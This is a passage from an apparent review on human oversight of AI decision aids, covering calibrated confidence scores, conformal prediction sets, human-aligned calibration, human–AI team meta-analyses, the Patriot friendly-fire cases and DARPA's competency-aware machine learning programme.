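Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, found no sign that correcting miscalibrated scores changes what people do. In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of the chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people acting as loan officers rated how likely they were to approve each loan, saw a neural network's estimate of the chance of repayment, and could then change their rating. Each person judged 20 cases and learned the outcome of each. Some saw raw probabilities and others saw corrected ones. The correction cut calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, yet people reported about the same trust in both versions, and their actions followed both about equally closely.

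This result need not contradict Li and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Nizri and colleagues measured the correlation between the displayed probability and the person's action. If every forecast of rain is ten points too high and people cancel their picnics accordingly, their actions will correlate with the forecasts just as well as if the forecasts were right, but they will cancel too many picnics. The correction method also never reverses the order of two probabilities, so it could hardly have changed this measure much. The study therefore gives little reason to think calibration is unimportant for good decisions.

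The same experiments included a second correction, based on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. According to the theory, people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. A standard formula for this is

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

Here $p$ is the stated probability, $w(p)$ is the weight a person gives it, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the distortion, with 1 meaning none. At $\gamma = 0.71$, an estimate for Americans from an international survey, people treat a stated 90% as 79% and a stated 10% as 17%. Nizri and colleagues applied the formula roughly in reverse. If people treat 90% as 80%, a developer who wants them to act on 80% would show them 90%.

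In both experiments, people's actions followed these adjusted probabilities more closely than the ordinary calibrated ones. But people can follow a number closely and still decide badly, and the adjusted probabilities are overconfident by design. That may be harmless for someone planning a picnic, but an analyst who checks only the labels below a fixed confidence cut-off would miss some that belong below it.

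Another group saw the adjusted probabilities paired with outcomes drawn at random. Their actions followed the numbers significantly less closely, so people notice when a score is worthless, at least if they learn the outcome straight after each case. This fits earlier work summarized in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), which found that stated confidence affects whether people believe an AI's answer is right, but the accuracy they observe has a stronger effect on whether they accept it. An analyst who seldom learns what was in the vehicle lacks the feedback needed to notice a worthless score.

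People's response to a confidence score can also depend on what the output claims. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants judged whether statements were truthful, with advice from an AI at five levels of confidence. They wrongly rejected confident judgments that accused someone of lying. They may have done so out of fairness, in which case a better display of confidence would not change much.

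The studies displayed confidence in different forms. Zhang and colleagues stated it as a frequency out of ten, rounded to the nearest whole number, so a confidence of 96% became "10 times out of 10", which looks like certainty. Li and colleagues showed a percentage with a pointer on a band of graded colour. Nizri and colleagues showed a probability. Each experiment used only one form, so the results don't show which is best.

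The clearest evidence on format still comes from the combat-identification study that compared a mesh with a pie chart. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* recommends systematically comparing confidence displays. None of the six studies it reviewed had formally analysed calibration. Confidence can also be expressed in words, but in one earlier study, hedged phrases lowered people's acceptance of answers without improving their accuracy.

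### Sets of possible answers

Conformal sets give the overseer a list of possible labels instead of a number. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 450 people each did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in an online comment, or saying what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the lists of three and the sets so that both contained the right label about equally often, and told people how often that was.

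People with conformal sets were the most accurate on all three tasks. They did 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations better than people without help, and 0.4 to 0.7 better than people who always saw three labels. The conformal sets averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 labels. They helped most when they contained only one label, which amounts to the model giving a single answer with high confidence. People also chose a label from the set about as often as the stated guarantee implied. On the emotion task, the sets contained the right label 92% of the time and people chose from them 92% of the time. The sets did not consistently make people faster.

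The trial doesn't show that sets are better than confidence scores, because no participants were shown one prediction with a score instead of a set. On two of the three tasks, the model's first choice was more accurate than people with sets. In the emotion task, the model was right 67% of the time and people with sets 59%. On a few kinds of object that the model often got wrong, such as bandages and buckets, people with sets tended to do worse than people without help. The sets' guarantee holds only on average, so people had no warning about those objects.

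Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, included the missing comparison and gave the sets a much harder test. Each of 600 participants labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. A quarter had no help. The others saw the model's top label with its score, its top ten labels with their scores, or a conformal set. Twelve of each person's 16 photographs had artificial blur, snow or frost added at full strength, which made them unlike the images the model was trained on.

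On easy distorted photographs, for which the model's first choice was always right, people who saw only that choice and its score were right 90% of the time. People with ten labels were right 86% of the time and people with sets 80%. The extra labels gave them more opportunities to pick a wrong one. Hard distorted photographs gave a different result:

| Photographs | No help | First choice with score | Ten labels with scores | Conformal set |
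|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard and distorted, shorter sets (about 30 labels) | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Hard and distorted, longer sets (about 91 labels) | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |
| All photographs | 41% | 63% | 64% | 66% |

The model's first choice was wrong for all ten of the hard photographs with shorter sets of labels, and people who saw it did worse than people with no help. This resembles the result for pilots who received wrong information about icing. Showing people a score beside the label did not protect them, because the distortion had made the scores unreliable too. The sets still contained the right label for nine of the ten photographs, so people using them could choose it. But for the photographs with longer sets, people did as well with no help as with a set of 91 labels.

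The sets' advantage on hard photographs may not carry over to other conditions. The distortion broke the assumption behind the conformal guarantee. The sets still grew long enough to keep the right label for most of the photographs, but the researchers say a different disturbance, such as a deliberate attack on the model, could have had the opposite effect. They also chose the photographs to balance easy and hard cases, so the overall figures in the table don't predict accuracy in ordinary use.

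The two trials' results are more consistent than their titles suggest. Cresswell and colleagues used 10 or 20 possible labels and undistorted material, which kept the sets short, and those sets helped. In the other trial, which used 1,000 possible labels, sets on hard undistorted photographs helped when they averaged about eight labels, and people using them were right 74% of the time. When the sets averaged about 50 labels, accuracy was only 53%. The vehicle analyst's position is closer to the first trial because her aid chooses only among truck, bus and car. But a set of all three would tell her only that the aid couldn't narrow the options.

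People were poor judges of which display helped them. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how much of their possible earnings they would pay to have the same display again. Those shown the first choice, ten labels or a set offered $1.70, $1.84 and $1.78 on average, but the displays had raised their earnings by only about $0.90 to $1.00. Organisations that ask operators which display they prefer may therefore learn little about which one improves their decisions.

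A set also omits information about likelihood that a score provides. According to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, the best way to use a set is not fully defined. Suppose the analyst sees "truck or bus" and may recommend a strike on a truck but never on a bus. She needs to know whether the chance of a bus is 5% or 45%, but the set is the same in both cases. Some researchers avoid this difficulty by requiring people to choose from the set. Zhang and colleagues describe a study by Straitouri and Rodriguez in which this rule tended to make decisions more accurate than free choice when the model was well calibrated. The rule has a serious drawback for an overseer, because it prevents her from giving the right answer whenever the set omits it.

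## Why better-calibrated trust need not improve decisions

In the income-prediction experiment, workers who saw the model's confidence followed the model more when its confidence was high, yet guessed no more accurately. To get as many right answers as possible, an overseer should accept the model's answer when it is more likely than hers to be right on the case at hand, and otherwise keep her own. This requires knowing both probabilities, but a confidence display gives her only the model's.

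### One model, two people

Suppose a model labels 100 items. It has high confidence in 60 of them and is right on 95% of those. It has low confidence in the other 40 and is right on 60% of those. A trainee and a veteran each work with the model. Without it, the trainee would be right on 80% of the high-confidence items and 55% of the low-confidence ones, and the veteran would be right on 80% and 75%.

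| | Right on 60 high-confidence items | Right on 40 low-confidence items | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 57 | 24 | 81 |
| Trainee alone | 48 | 22 | 70 |
| Veteran alone | 48 | 30 | 78 |
| Trainee, accepting only high-confidence answers | 57 | 22 | 79 |
| Veteran, accepting only high-confidence answers | 57 | 30 | 87 |

Suppose both know exactly how often the model is right in each group, so their trust in it is perfectly calibrated. The trainee gains nothing from this because the model is more accurate than she is in both groups. She should always accept its answer, which gets her the same 81 as someone who never looked at the model's confidence. The veteran gets 87 because, like the analyst who was good at hazy images, he is more accurate than the model where it is weak.

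The trainee may still be able to improve on the model's answers, since 55% is only her average. Suppose she feels sure about 20 of the low-confidence items and gets 80% of them right, but gets only 30% of the other 20 right, about what guessing among three labels would give. If the model is right on 60% of each 20, she should keep her own answers where she feels sure and accept the model's elsewhere. She would then get 16 plus 12 right on the low-confidence items, and 85 right overall. But this works only if how sure she feels is a good guide to whether she is right, and if the model's accuracy doesn't change with how sure she feels.

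### When a calibrated score does not fit the person

A calibrated 60% is an average over all the items that get that score. An overseer has already formed an opinion about the item in front of her, often from evidence the model lacks, and the model's accuracy among items with the same score can easily depend on how sure she feels. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that this can prevent a rational person from making the best use of a perfectly calibrated model. They were trying to explain why people find it hard to learn from confidence values when to trust a model. In an earlier study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, people sometimes made better decisions with uncalibrated probabilities than with calibrated ones.

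Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez consider yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to report a vehicle as a truck. The analyst has her own confidence that it is a truck, and then sees the aid's. They assume that for a rational person, more confidence from either source never turns a yes into a no. If she would report a truck when both she and the aid are 70% confident, she would also report one when both are 80% confident. They prove that there are infinitely many situations in which every decision rule that meets this assumption falls short of the best possible one, even though the aid is perfectly calibrated and the analyst's own confidence rises with the true probability.

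Their proof includes a small example with two unspecified probabilities. Setting these to 20% and 80%, with 100 images for each combination of confidences that occurs, gives the following shares of images that really show a truck:

| Analyst's own confidence | Aid shows 40% | Aid shows 50% | Aid shows 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | no images | no images |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | no images |
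| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The aid is perfectly calibrated. For example, 120 of the 300 images it marks 40% are trucks. The analyst's confidence is informative too, since trucks make up 20% of the images when it is low, 50% when it is medium and 60% when it is high. Someone who knew the whole table would report a truck in the three cells marked 80% and be right on 480 of the 600 images. But to do that, an analyst with high confidence would have to report a truck when the aid shows 40% and not when it shows 50%. Nobody who takes the percentages at face value would try this. If she always treats more confidence as more reason to report a truck, she can get at most 420 right, which is 60 more than she or the aid would get alone but 60 fewer than the 480 possible with the whole table.

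The researchers acknowledge that the example is artificial. A single reversal of this kind is enough to rule out the best decisions, but a small one makes decisions only slightly worse, and the proof doesn't show how often reversals happen in practice. A better aid won't necessarily remove them. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that the problem can arise even if the aid's score is the true probability given all the information the aid has, because the analyst may have other information.

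They also give a condition that prevents it, which they call human-alignment. (This has nothing to do with whether an AI shares human values.) Let $Y=1$ mean that the vehicle is a truck, $B$ the aid's confidence that it is, and $H$ the analyst's. The aid is aligned with her, to within a tolerance $\alpha$, if

$$P(Y=1\mid B=b',H=h')-P(Y=1\mid B=b'',H=h'')\le\alpha$$

whenever $b'\le b''$ and $h'\le h''$. In words, if neither the aid's confidence nor the analyst's goes down from one group of images to another, the share of trucks must not go down by more than $\alpha$. (The full definition also lets engineers leave out a small fraction of cases.) With perfect alignment, where $\alpha$ is zero, the percentages in the table would never fall as one reads to the right or down. Here they fall from 80% to 20%, so $\alpha$ would have to be 0.6.

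If the condition holds, at least one rational rule performs nearly as well as the best possible rule. When a right answer is worth one point and a wrong one nothing, the loss is at most $2.5\alpha$, so a tolerance of $\alpha = 0.02$ means at most five fewer right answers in 100.

Multicalibration, which makes scores accurate for many groups at once, achieves alignment if the groups are the levels of the person's own confidence. The system would ask the analyst how sure she is and then show a score calibrated on images about which she was equally sure. In the example, when her confidence is high, the system would show 80% where it now shows 40%, and 20% where it now shows 50%. The analyst would have to state her confidence before seeing the aid's score, and developers would need a record of her judgments on images with known answers.

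The 2023 paper tested the idea on data that other researchers had collected, in which 471 Americans made about 15,000 judgments on four tasks: dating paintings, spotting sarcasm in online comments, recognising cities in photographs and guessing incomes. Whatever people thought at first, their confidence rose more when the classifier's confidence was higher, which fits the assumption about rational decisions. People with advice did better than the classifier alone only on the city task, where alignment was almost perfect. But the tasks differ in many other ways, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez urged caution about their conclusions until someone had varied alignment within a single task.

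In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) ran an experiment using a card game. Each player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black ones, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile and said how likely it was to be red. The player then saw an AI's estimate and could change the guess. Each player played 24 rounds. The AI was perfectly calibrated by design, and the researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards players saw. In the worst-aligned group, they tilted the cards towards the AI's estimate, so that if the pile was redder than the AI estimated, the player saw too few red cards. Another group saw a fair sample, and a third saw cards tilted the other way. Each group had about 100 players.

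When players first guessed the less common colour in the pile, those in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the more common one. However, the groups had also seen different cards, so alignment was not the only difference. A fourth group, which provides a cleaner test, saw cards tilted the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but the researchers used data from separate participants to adjust the AI's estimates to fit players' own confidence. This cut the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, but players chose the more common colour only about two percentage points more often. When their first guess had been wrong, even that gain was uncertain.

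The experiment gives another reason not to choose an aid by its calibration error alone. Among the three groups whose AI the researchers did not adjust, measured calibration error was lowest (0.036) in the worst-aligned group and highest (0.090) in one of the better-aligned groups. The best accuracy any rational rule could have achieved was nearly the same in every group, so the limit in the 2023 proof can't explain why the worst-aligned players did so much worse. The researchers suggest that alignment also makes it easier for people to learn when to rely on the AI.

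### How well people judge their own chances

The trainee who kept her own answers on 20 items benefited only because her confidence was accurate. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested how accurate people's self-confidence is and whether correcting it helps. They used the income-guessing task, with a model that was right on nine of ten high-confidence cases and six of ten low-confidence ones.

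In their first study, 94 people stated how sure they were of each guess before seeing the model's. People whose self-confidence was further from their actual accuracy tended to under-rely on the model more (correlation 0.40) and also to over-rely on it more (0.34). Some of this may reflect skill, because the researchers counted people as over-reliant whenever they and the model ended up with the same wrong answer, even if they had already chosen it on their own. About half the participants also saw the model's confidence. They accepted fewer of its wrong answers but rejected more of its right ones, and were no more accurate overall.

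In the second study, 241 people worked without a model while the researchers tried three ways of correcting self-confidence:

- One group had to think of reasons why their answer might be wrong.
- Another could bet coins on each answer.
- A third did 20 practice cases, learned the right answers and saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy.

Giving reasons and practising each brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy than in a group that got no help, but betting did not. The group without help had the worst-calibrated self-confidence, yet it rated its self-confidence as more appropriate than either of the improved groups rated theirs. An organisation therefore can't rely on asking its overseers to find out whether they know their own limits.

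The third study gave 57 people the practice session and 60 people no session, then showed everyone the model's answers and confidence. When people disagreed with the model, those who had practised were more likely to go with whichever answer, theirs or the model's, had the higher confidence. This is a practical version of the deferral rule, and it is sound when both confidences are calibrated and rest on independent evidence. But a person who disagrees with a model should also trust it less than its displayed confidence suggests. If an analyst is 70% sure that a vehicle is a bus, the aid is 80% sure it is a truck, and no other label is possible, she should go with the truck. Assuming trucks and buses are equally common, the chance that it is a truck is only about 63%.

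People who had practised rejected fewer of the model's right answers and had higher final accuracy than those who had not. Only the practised group beat the model's 75%. But they were already right 78% of the time before they saw the model's answers, and seeing those answers did not significantly improve their accuracy. The two groups were about equally accurate on cases where the person and the model first disagreed, which test reliance most directly. The practice session also gave the practised group 20 extra cases with answers, so it may mainly have taught them to guess incomes. The result is a good reason to train overseers, but weak evidence that better-calibrated self-confidence helps them decide when to defer.

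Following the more confident party also led to some mistakes. When the model was confident but wrong, or unsure but right, people who had practised made more mistakes than those who hadn't. Ma and colleagues expect the benefits to outweigh the extra mistakes if the model is well calibrated, because such cases will then be less common.

### The average over 106 experiments

The veteran and the model are complementary, but this seems to be unusual. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments produced 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' *g*, a difference measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples.

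| Humans and AI together, compared with | Effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, where humans were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, when choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
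| The better of the two, when creating something open-ended | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

AI helped people, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. That comparison matters even when the law requires an overseer, because she can always match the AI by accepting everything. Where the AI is the better of the two, the shortfall therefore measures how much her interventions worsened the results. These are averages on the researchers' chosen measures, mostly accuracy or quality, and an overseer may be worth having to prevent a few very serious errors that barely affect such averages.

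Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the model was right 73% of the time on each task. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the model, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the model. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. A simpler explanation, as with the trainee and the veteran, may be that a more skilled person has more to add where the model is weak than a less skilled one, even if both understand the model equally well.

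Neither displaying the AI's confidence nor providing explanations made a statistically significant difference to how well people working with AI performed, compared with people alone or with the better of the person and the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues say that these features do not affect how well people and AI work together, and suggest that researchers give them less attention. The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because the experiments with and without confidence scores also used different tasks, people and models. Chance explains only about 2% of the variation in the comparison with the better of the two, so a modest benefit from displayed confidence could be lost among the other differences. The analysis also sorted experiments by whether they displayed confidence, not by whether the scores were calibrated or told people anything they could use. Still, if merely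 displaying a score had a large and dependable benefit, it would probably have shown up across 370 comparisons.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reply in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the average is pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no way to learn when to defer. They reviewed all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical experiment lasted one session, with 30 tasks, no practice and no information about which answers had been right. Only ten papers had conditions in which people were told the right answer during the main task, and only three of those looked at how people's use of the AI changed over time.

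This could matter for the deferral rule. In an experiment like the one with the trainee and the veteran, about 12 of 30 tasks would have low confidence. Even with feedback, 12 tasks are too few for a participant to learn whether she beats the model on low-confidence tasks, and without feedback she can't learn this at all. Berger and colleagues cite a related argument by Hullman and colleagues that in some of these experiments, even an ideally rational participant could not have identified the right response.

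Where people had feedback, the pair did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), and where they had none, slightly worse (−0.17). Both estimates are compatible with no effect, and the difference is uncertain too. The contrast was sharper in studies that also showed explanations:

| Studies with explanations | Effect against the better of the two (*g*) | 95% credible interval |
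|---|---|---|
| With feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check the AI's reliability against the outcomes. Haag's meta-analysis found that explanations add little on average, perhaps because it combined studies where they helped with studies where they did harm. But the positive estimate rests on only 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. No study in the collection randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so studies with feedback may differ from the others in other ways. Berger and colleagues call their results correlational and ask for experiments that vary the opportunity to learn. The preprint's title, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (2026), is less cautious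 than the published one.

Feedback alone may not improve decisions either. It did not do so in the city-photograph experiments, and Berger and colleagues accept that it helps only when it is accurate and prompt and people can see features that predict the outcome.

The vehicle analyst seldom gets such feedback, but her organisation could create some by mixing images with known answers into her work and recording how often she is right when the aid's confidence is low. This would provide the probability that the display leaves out, but slowly. If she got 30 of 40 such images right, her true accuracy could be between about 60% and 86%, which is barely enough to show that she does better than an aid that is right 60% of the time.

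## Maps of where a model is competent

The 40 images with known answers would show the vehicle analyst roughly how she compares with the aid in haze, but she would need 40 more for dusk and another 40 for the coast. The aid's accuracy in each condition doesn't depend on who uses it, so somebody can measure it once and give every analyst the results. Developers make these competence maps in four main ways. They can declare the conditions a system is meant for, measure its accuracy in each condition, search its record for regions where it errs, or build a detector that flags inputs unlike the training data.

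### Declared limits and the Patriot batteries

The easiest map to make is a list of conditions for which the developer vouches for the system, such as daylight, dry roads and speeds below 60 km/h. Makers of self-driving cars call this the operational design domain. Developers base the list on engineering judgment and knowledge of the training data, and legal duties to state a system's limits mostly require this kind of map. The overseer uses the system if her situation is on the list, although its accuracy may vary a great deal between the listed conditions. If her situation isn't on the list, she can't tell from the list how much worse the system will be.

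A known limit also has to reach the person who needs it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries, which fire at both aircraft and incoming missiles, shot down a British and an American fighter, killing three airmen. After a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another US fighter, that fighter bombed a radar. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* adds that Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and that the official inquiry called the system a "substantial success".

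The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, carried out that inquiry. SpaceNews reported from its public summary that the batteries had too much autonomy, that their systems for telling friend from foe performed poorly, and that crews could not combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. An accurate map of the system's competence would therefore have shown at least that it was good at hitting ballistic missiles and poor at recognising friendly aircraft. In a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the Board called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

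It is harder to establish what the crews knew. Patriot operators see the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports that the crew that shot down the British Tornado had 60 seconds to decide. The British inquiry found that the crew's training had focused on generic threats, not on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. This suggests that the crew had not received information about the weakness in a form they could use.

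Knowing about it might not have been enough, because a crew that doubted the icon would still have had only a minute to act and a procedure that allowed them to fire. Aerospace Daily & Defense Report noted that US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder, the device on the Tornado that should have identified it as friendly, and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures. If the Army had taken the second row seriously, it could have changed the procedure, for example by requiring a second source of evidence before firing on anything that might be an aircraft.

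### Accuracy by condition

A list of approved conditions gives no numbers. Developers who have labelled test cases, and a record of the conditions in each, can supply them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, gave people a card about a model that looks for traffic lights in blurred road photographs. It contained these figures:

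| Photographs | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 78% |
| More than five traffic lights | 90% |
| One to four traffic lights | 62% |
| No traffic lights | 86% |
| No cars | 83% |
| Few pedestrians | 76% |
| Daytime or overcast | 75% |

Accuracy varies most with the number of traffic lights, which the user needs the model to find out. The 62% is a hit rate, like the airport detector's 95%, not a predictive value. Conditions the user can see for herself, such as daylight, change accuracy by only a few points. The card's rows also overlap, so she can't tell from them how the model does on a daytime street with no cars.

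These are faults of one card. A better card would use only conditions that the user can recognise and would report predictive values. It would also need a row for each combination of conditions that matters, which can require extensive testing.

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial. The chance that it gets through $n$ independent trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$. If that chance is below 5%, a clean record is good evidence that the failure rate is lower than $p$. The borderline case is

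$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Testers who see no failures in 300 trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. If the map covers five kinds of weather, four times of day, three kinds of terrain and two cameras, it has 120 combinations of conditions. Supporting a 1% limit for each combination takes 120 × 300 = 36,000 trials without a failure.

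Even a very good system would probably fail at least once in 300 trials on some of the 120 combinations. If its true failure rate is one in 1,000, it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in each set of 300 trials, so about 31 combinations would record a failure and need more testing. With one failure, testers need about 475 trials in total to support the same limit on the failure rate. The trials also have to be independent, and 300 frames from one video are closer to a single trial.

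A rougher map takes far fewer trials. Setting an upper limit of 10% on the error rate takes only 30 error-free trials per combination of conditions, or 3,600 in all. Where a system errs often, as the vehicle aid does in haze, 100 images are enough to estimate its accuracy to within about ten percentage points. Testers can also save trials by testing each condition separately, if they assume that haze lowers accuracy as much at dusk as at noon. But the combinations where this assumption fails may be the ones an overseer most needs to know about.

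### Regions found in the data

Testers can only make rows for conditions they thought to record. Another approach is to look for the places where a model does badly and then work out what they have in common. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, have developers do this through testing, and then write descriptions for users of how the model performs on particular subgroups. Mozannar and colleagues automated the work. Their method needs cases with known answers, the model's answers, people's own answers, and a record of when people chose to use the model. It then works as follows:

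1. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, arranged so that images with similar descriptions have similar numbers.
2. An algorithm looks for a cluster of nearby images where one simple rule, "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would prevent the most mistakes compared with what people do already. The cluster can't be too small or too large, and the algorithm can require that the rule be right for most of its images.
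3. A language model reads captions of 15 images from inside the cluster and five from outside, and writes a description that separates them.
4. The algorithm finds the outside image that best fits the description and the inside image that fits it worst. The language model revises the description to deal with both, and this step repeats.

The last step corrects mistakes in the descriptions. In one example, the cluster contains images of empty highways at night, but the first description left out that the roads were empty, because captions mention cars only when cars are present. A busy city street then turned up as a counterexample, and after two rounds the description was of a "clear and uncongested highway during the night".

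The overseer sees this sentence, the rule, and how accurate people and the model are in that region. The sentence is easy to use, but it only approximates the cluster, and the cluster may not be meaningful. Mozannar and colleagues tested this by simulating a model and a person with known strengths and weaknesses, such as a model that is good in daylight and bad on highways, and checking whether the algorithm found them. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is chance, the algorithm scored 0.02 on road photographs, 0.07 on general photographs and 0.17 on exam questions. Three other methods did no better overall. All four scored higher on a second measure.

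The rules could still be useful. The researchers calculated that someone who followed them on new road photographs would be wrong 17.8% of the time, compared with about 19% with the other methods. So a region can improve decisions without corresponding to a real weakness that a person would recognise, and an overseer would be unwise to treat its description as an explanation of why the model fails.

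### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

All three maps describe conditions that someone has already encountered. For unseen conditions, such as the dust storm that nobody photographed, developers can build a detector that compares each new input with the training data and warns the overseer when the difference is large. The main advantage of this detector is that developers can build it without examples of failure.

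*Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) similarly has a simulated delivery robot compare what it encounters with what it predicted. Before setting out, the robot simulates the trip to estimate its chance of success. On the way, it compares the number of craters and dust patches in view with the number it predicted. If the observation is too improbable (0.05 or less on a scale from 0 to 1), the robot simulates the rest of the trip again and may choose another destination. When the researchers moved the obstacles partway through, this robot completed significantly more deliveries than one that only made an estimate at the start. The study had no human participants.

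The robot simulates the trip again because an unfamiliar scene may be harmless, such as one with an extra crater beside the route. A detector that only compares inputs with the training data can't separate harmless differences from harmful ones, so the overseer learns that an image is unusual but not whether the label is wrong. Even when nothing has changed, a continuous measurement with a threshold of 0.05 triggers a false warning on about one ordinary reading in 20. The robot would only have to do a little extra computation, but the vehicle analyst would get about 50 false warnings in 1,000 images.

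Models can also make dangerous errors on familiar inputs. The network that ranked asthmatics as low-risk was trained on many such patients, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would not have flagged them.

### DARPA's competency-aware systems

In January 2019 DARPA announced the Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme to build systems that assess their own performance as conditions change and report it to the people working with them. In DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), the programme manager Jiangying Zhou gives the example of a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One can tell a person from an object with 90% accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times, while the other is 99% accurate but has done it fewer than 100 times.

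A passenger choosing between a car that made 100 errors in 1,000 attempts and one that made 1 error in about 100 should probably take the second. Its record is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%, whereas the first car's record puts its rate at 8% or more. The second car's short record would matter if those attempts had all been in lighter rain than the passenger faces, so a map needs to include the test conditions as well as the number of attempts.

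Planer and Sierchio (2022), in *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, describe the system built by the contractor BAE Systems. They generated 80,000 simulated driving images in conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained a neural network on half of them to estimate the distance to obstacles. An obstacle within eight metres required a manoeuvre. They recorded the network's performance and internal activity patterns on the training images, and grouped similar patterns into "strategies". They then used a statistical method better known for sorting documents into topics to sort the images into conditions, such as darkness, that were associated with particular strategies and levels of performance.

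Other models use these conditions to predict how well the network will do on a new image and which strategy it will use. If an image is dark but the network responds with a strategy it normally uses in sunshine, its estimate is suspect. An operator can also set a requirement, such as that in sunshine the car must detect 99% of obstacles in time to avoid them. The system recognises the sunshine, estimates the chance that the network will mistake a near obstacle for a distant one, and suggests an alternative if that chance is too high. (Planer and Sierchio write that it does so when the network's chance of failure exceeds 99%. They presumably mean when its chance of success falls below 99%, since otherwise the requirement would do almost nothing.)

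The system therefore combines a table of accuracy by condition with regions learned from data. The researchers also mention using the learned conditions to notice inputs unlike the training data. They scored it on measures from the programme:

| Measure | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Identifying the conditions that affect performance | Over 95% |
| Correctness | Predicting the network's strategy | 90% for a single strategy, 100% for a range of likely ones |
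| Fidelity | Performance falling within the predicted band | 80% using a few conditions, 99% using all of them |
| Reliability | Meeting the operator's requirement | No figure |

The fidelity scores are the most informative for an overseer. The summary she could read, with a few combinations of conditions, was right 80% of the time. Reaching 99% took the full set of learned conditions, which a computer can use to trigger an alternative but a person could hardly keep in mind. The only measure without a result is reliability, which would have shown whether the alternatives made the car safer.

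The network's performance on its own training images is also a poor basis for a map because, as Mozannar and colleagues warn, such images make a model look better than it is. Planer and Sierchio don't state which images their scores come from. All of their images were simulated, and they report no test with operators. DARPA's *CAML* page lists the programme as complete.

DARPA also funded the delivery robot. The same Colorado researchers had earlier tested a simpler self-assessment with people. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), 155 online workers guided a simulated robot past craters, either steering it themselves or letting it drive. On some tasks, a line above the map rated the robot's chances of success from "very bad" to "very good", based on 100 simulated runs.

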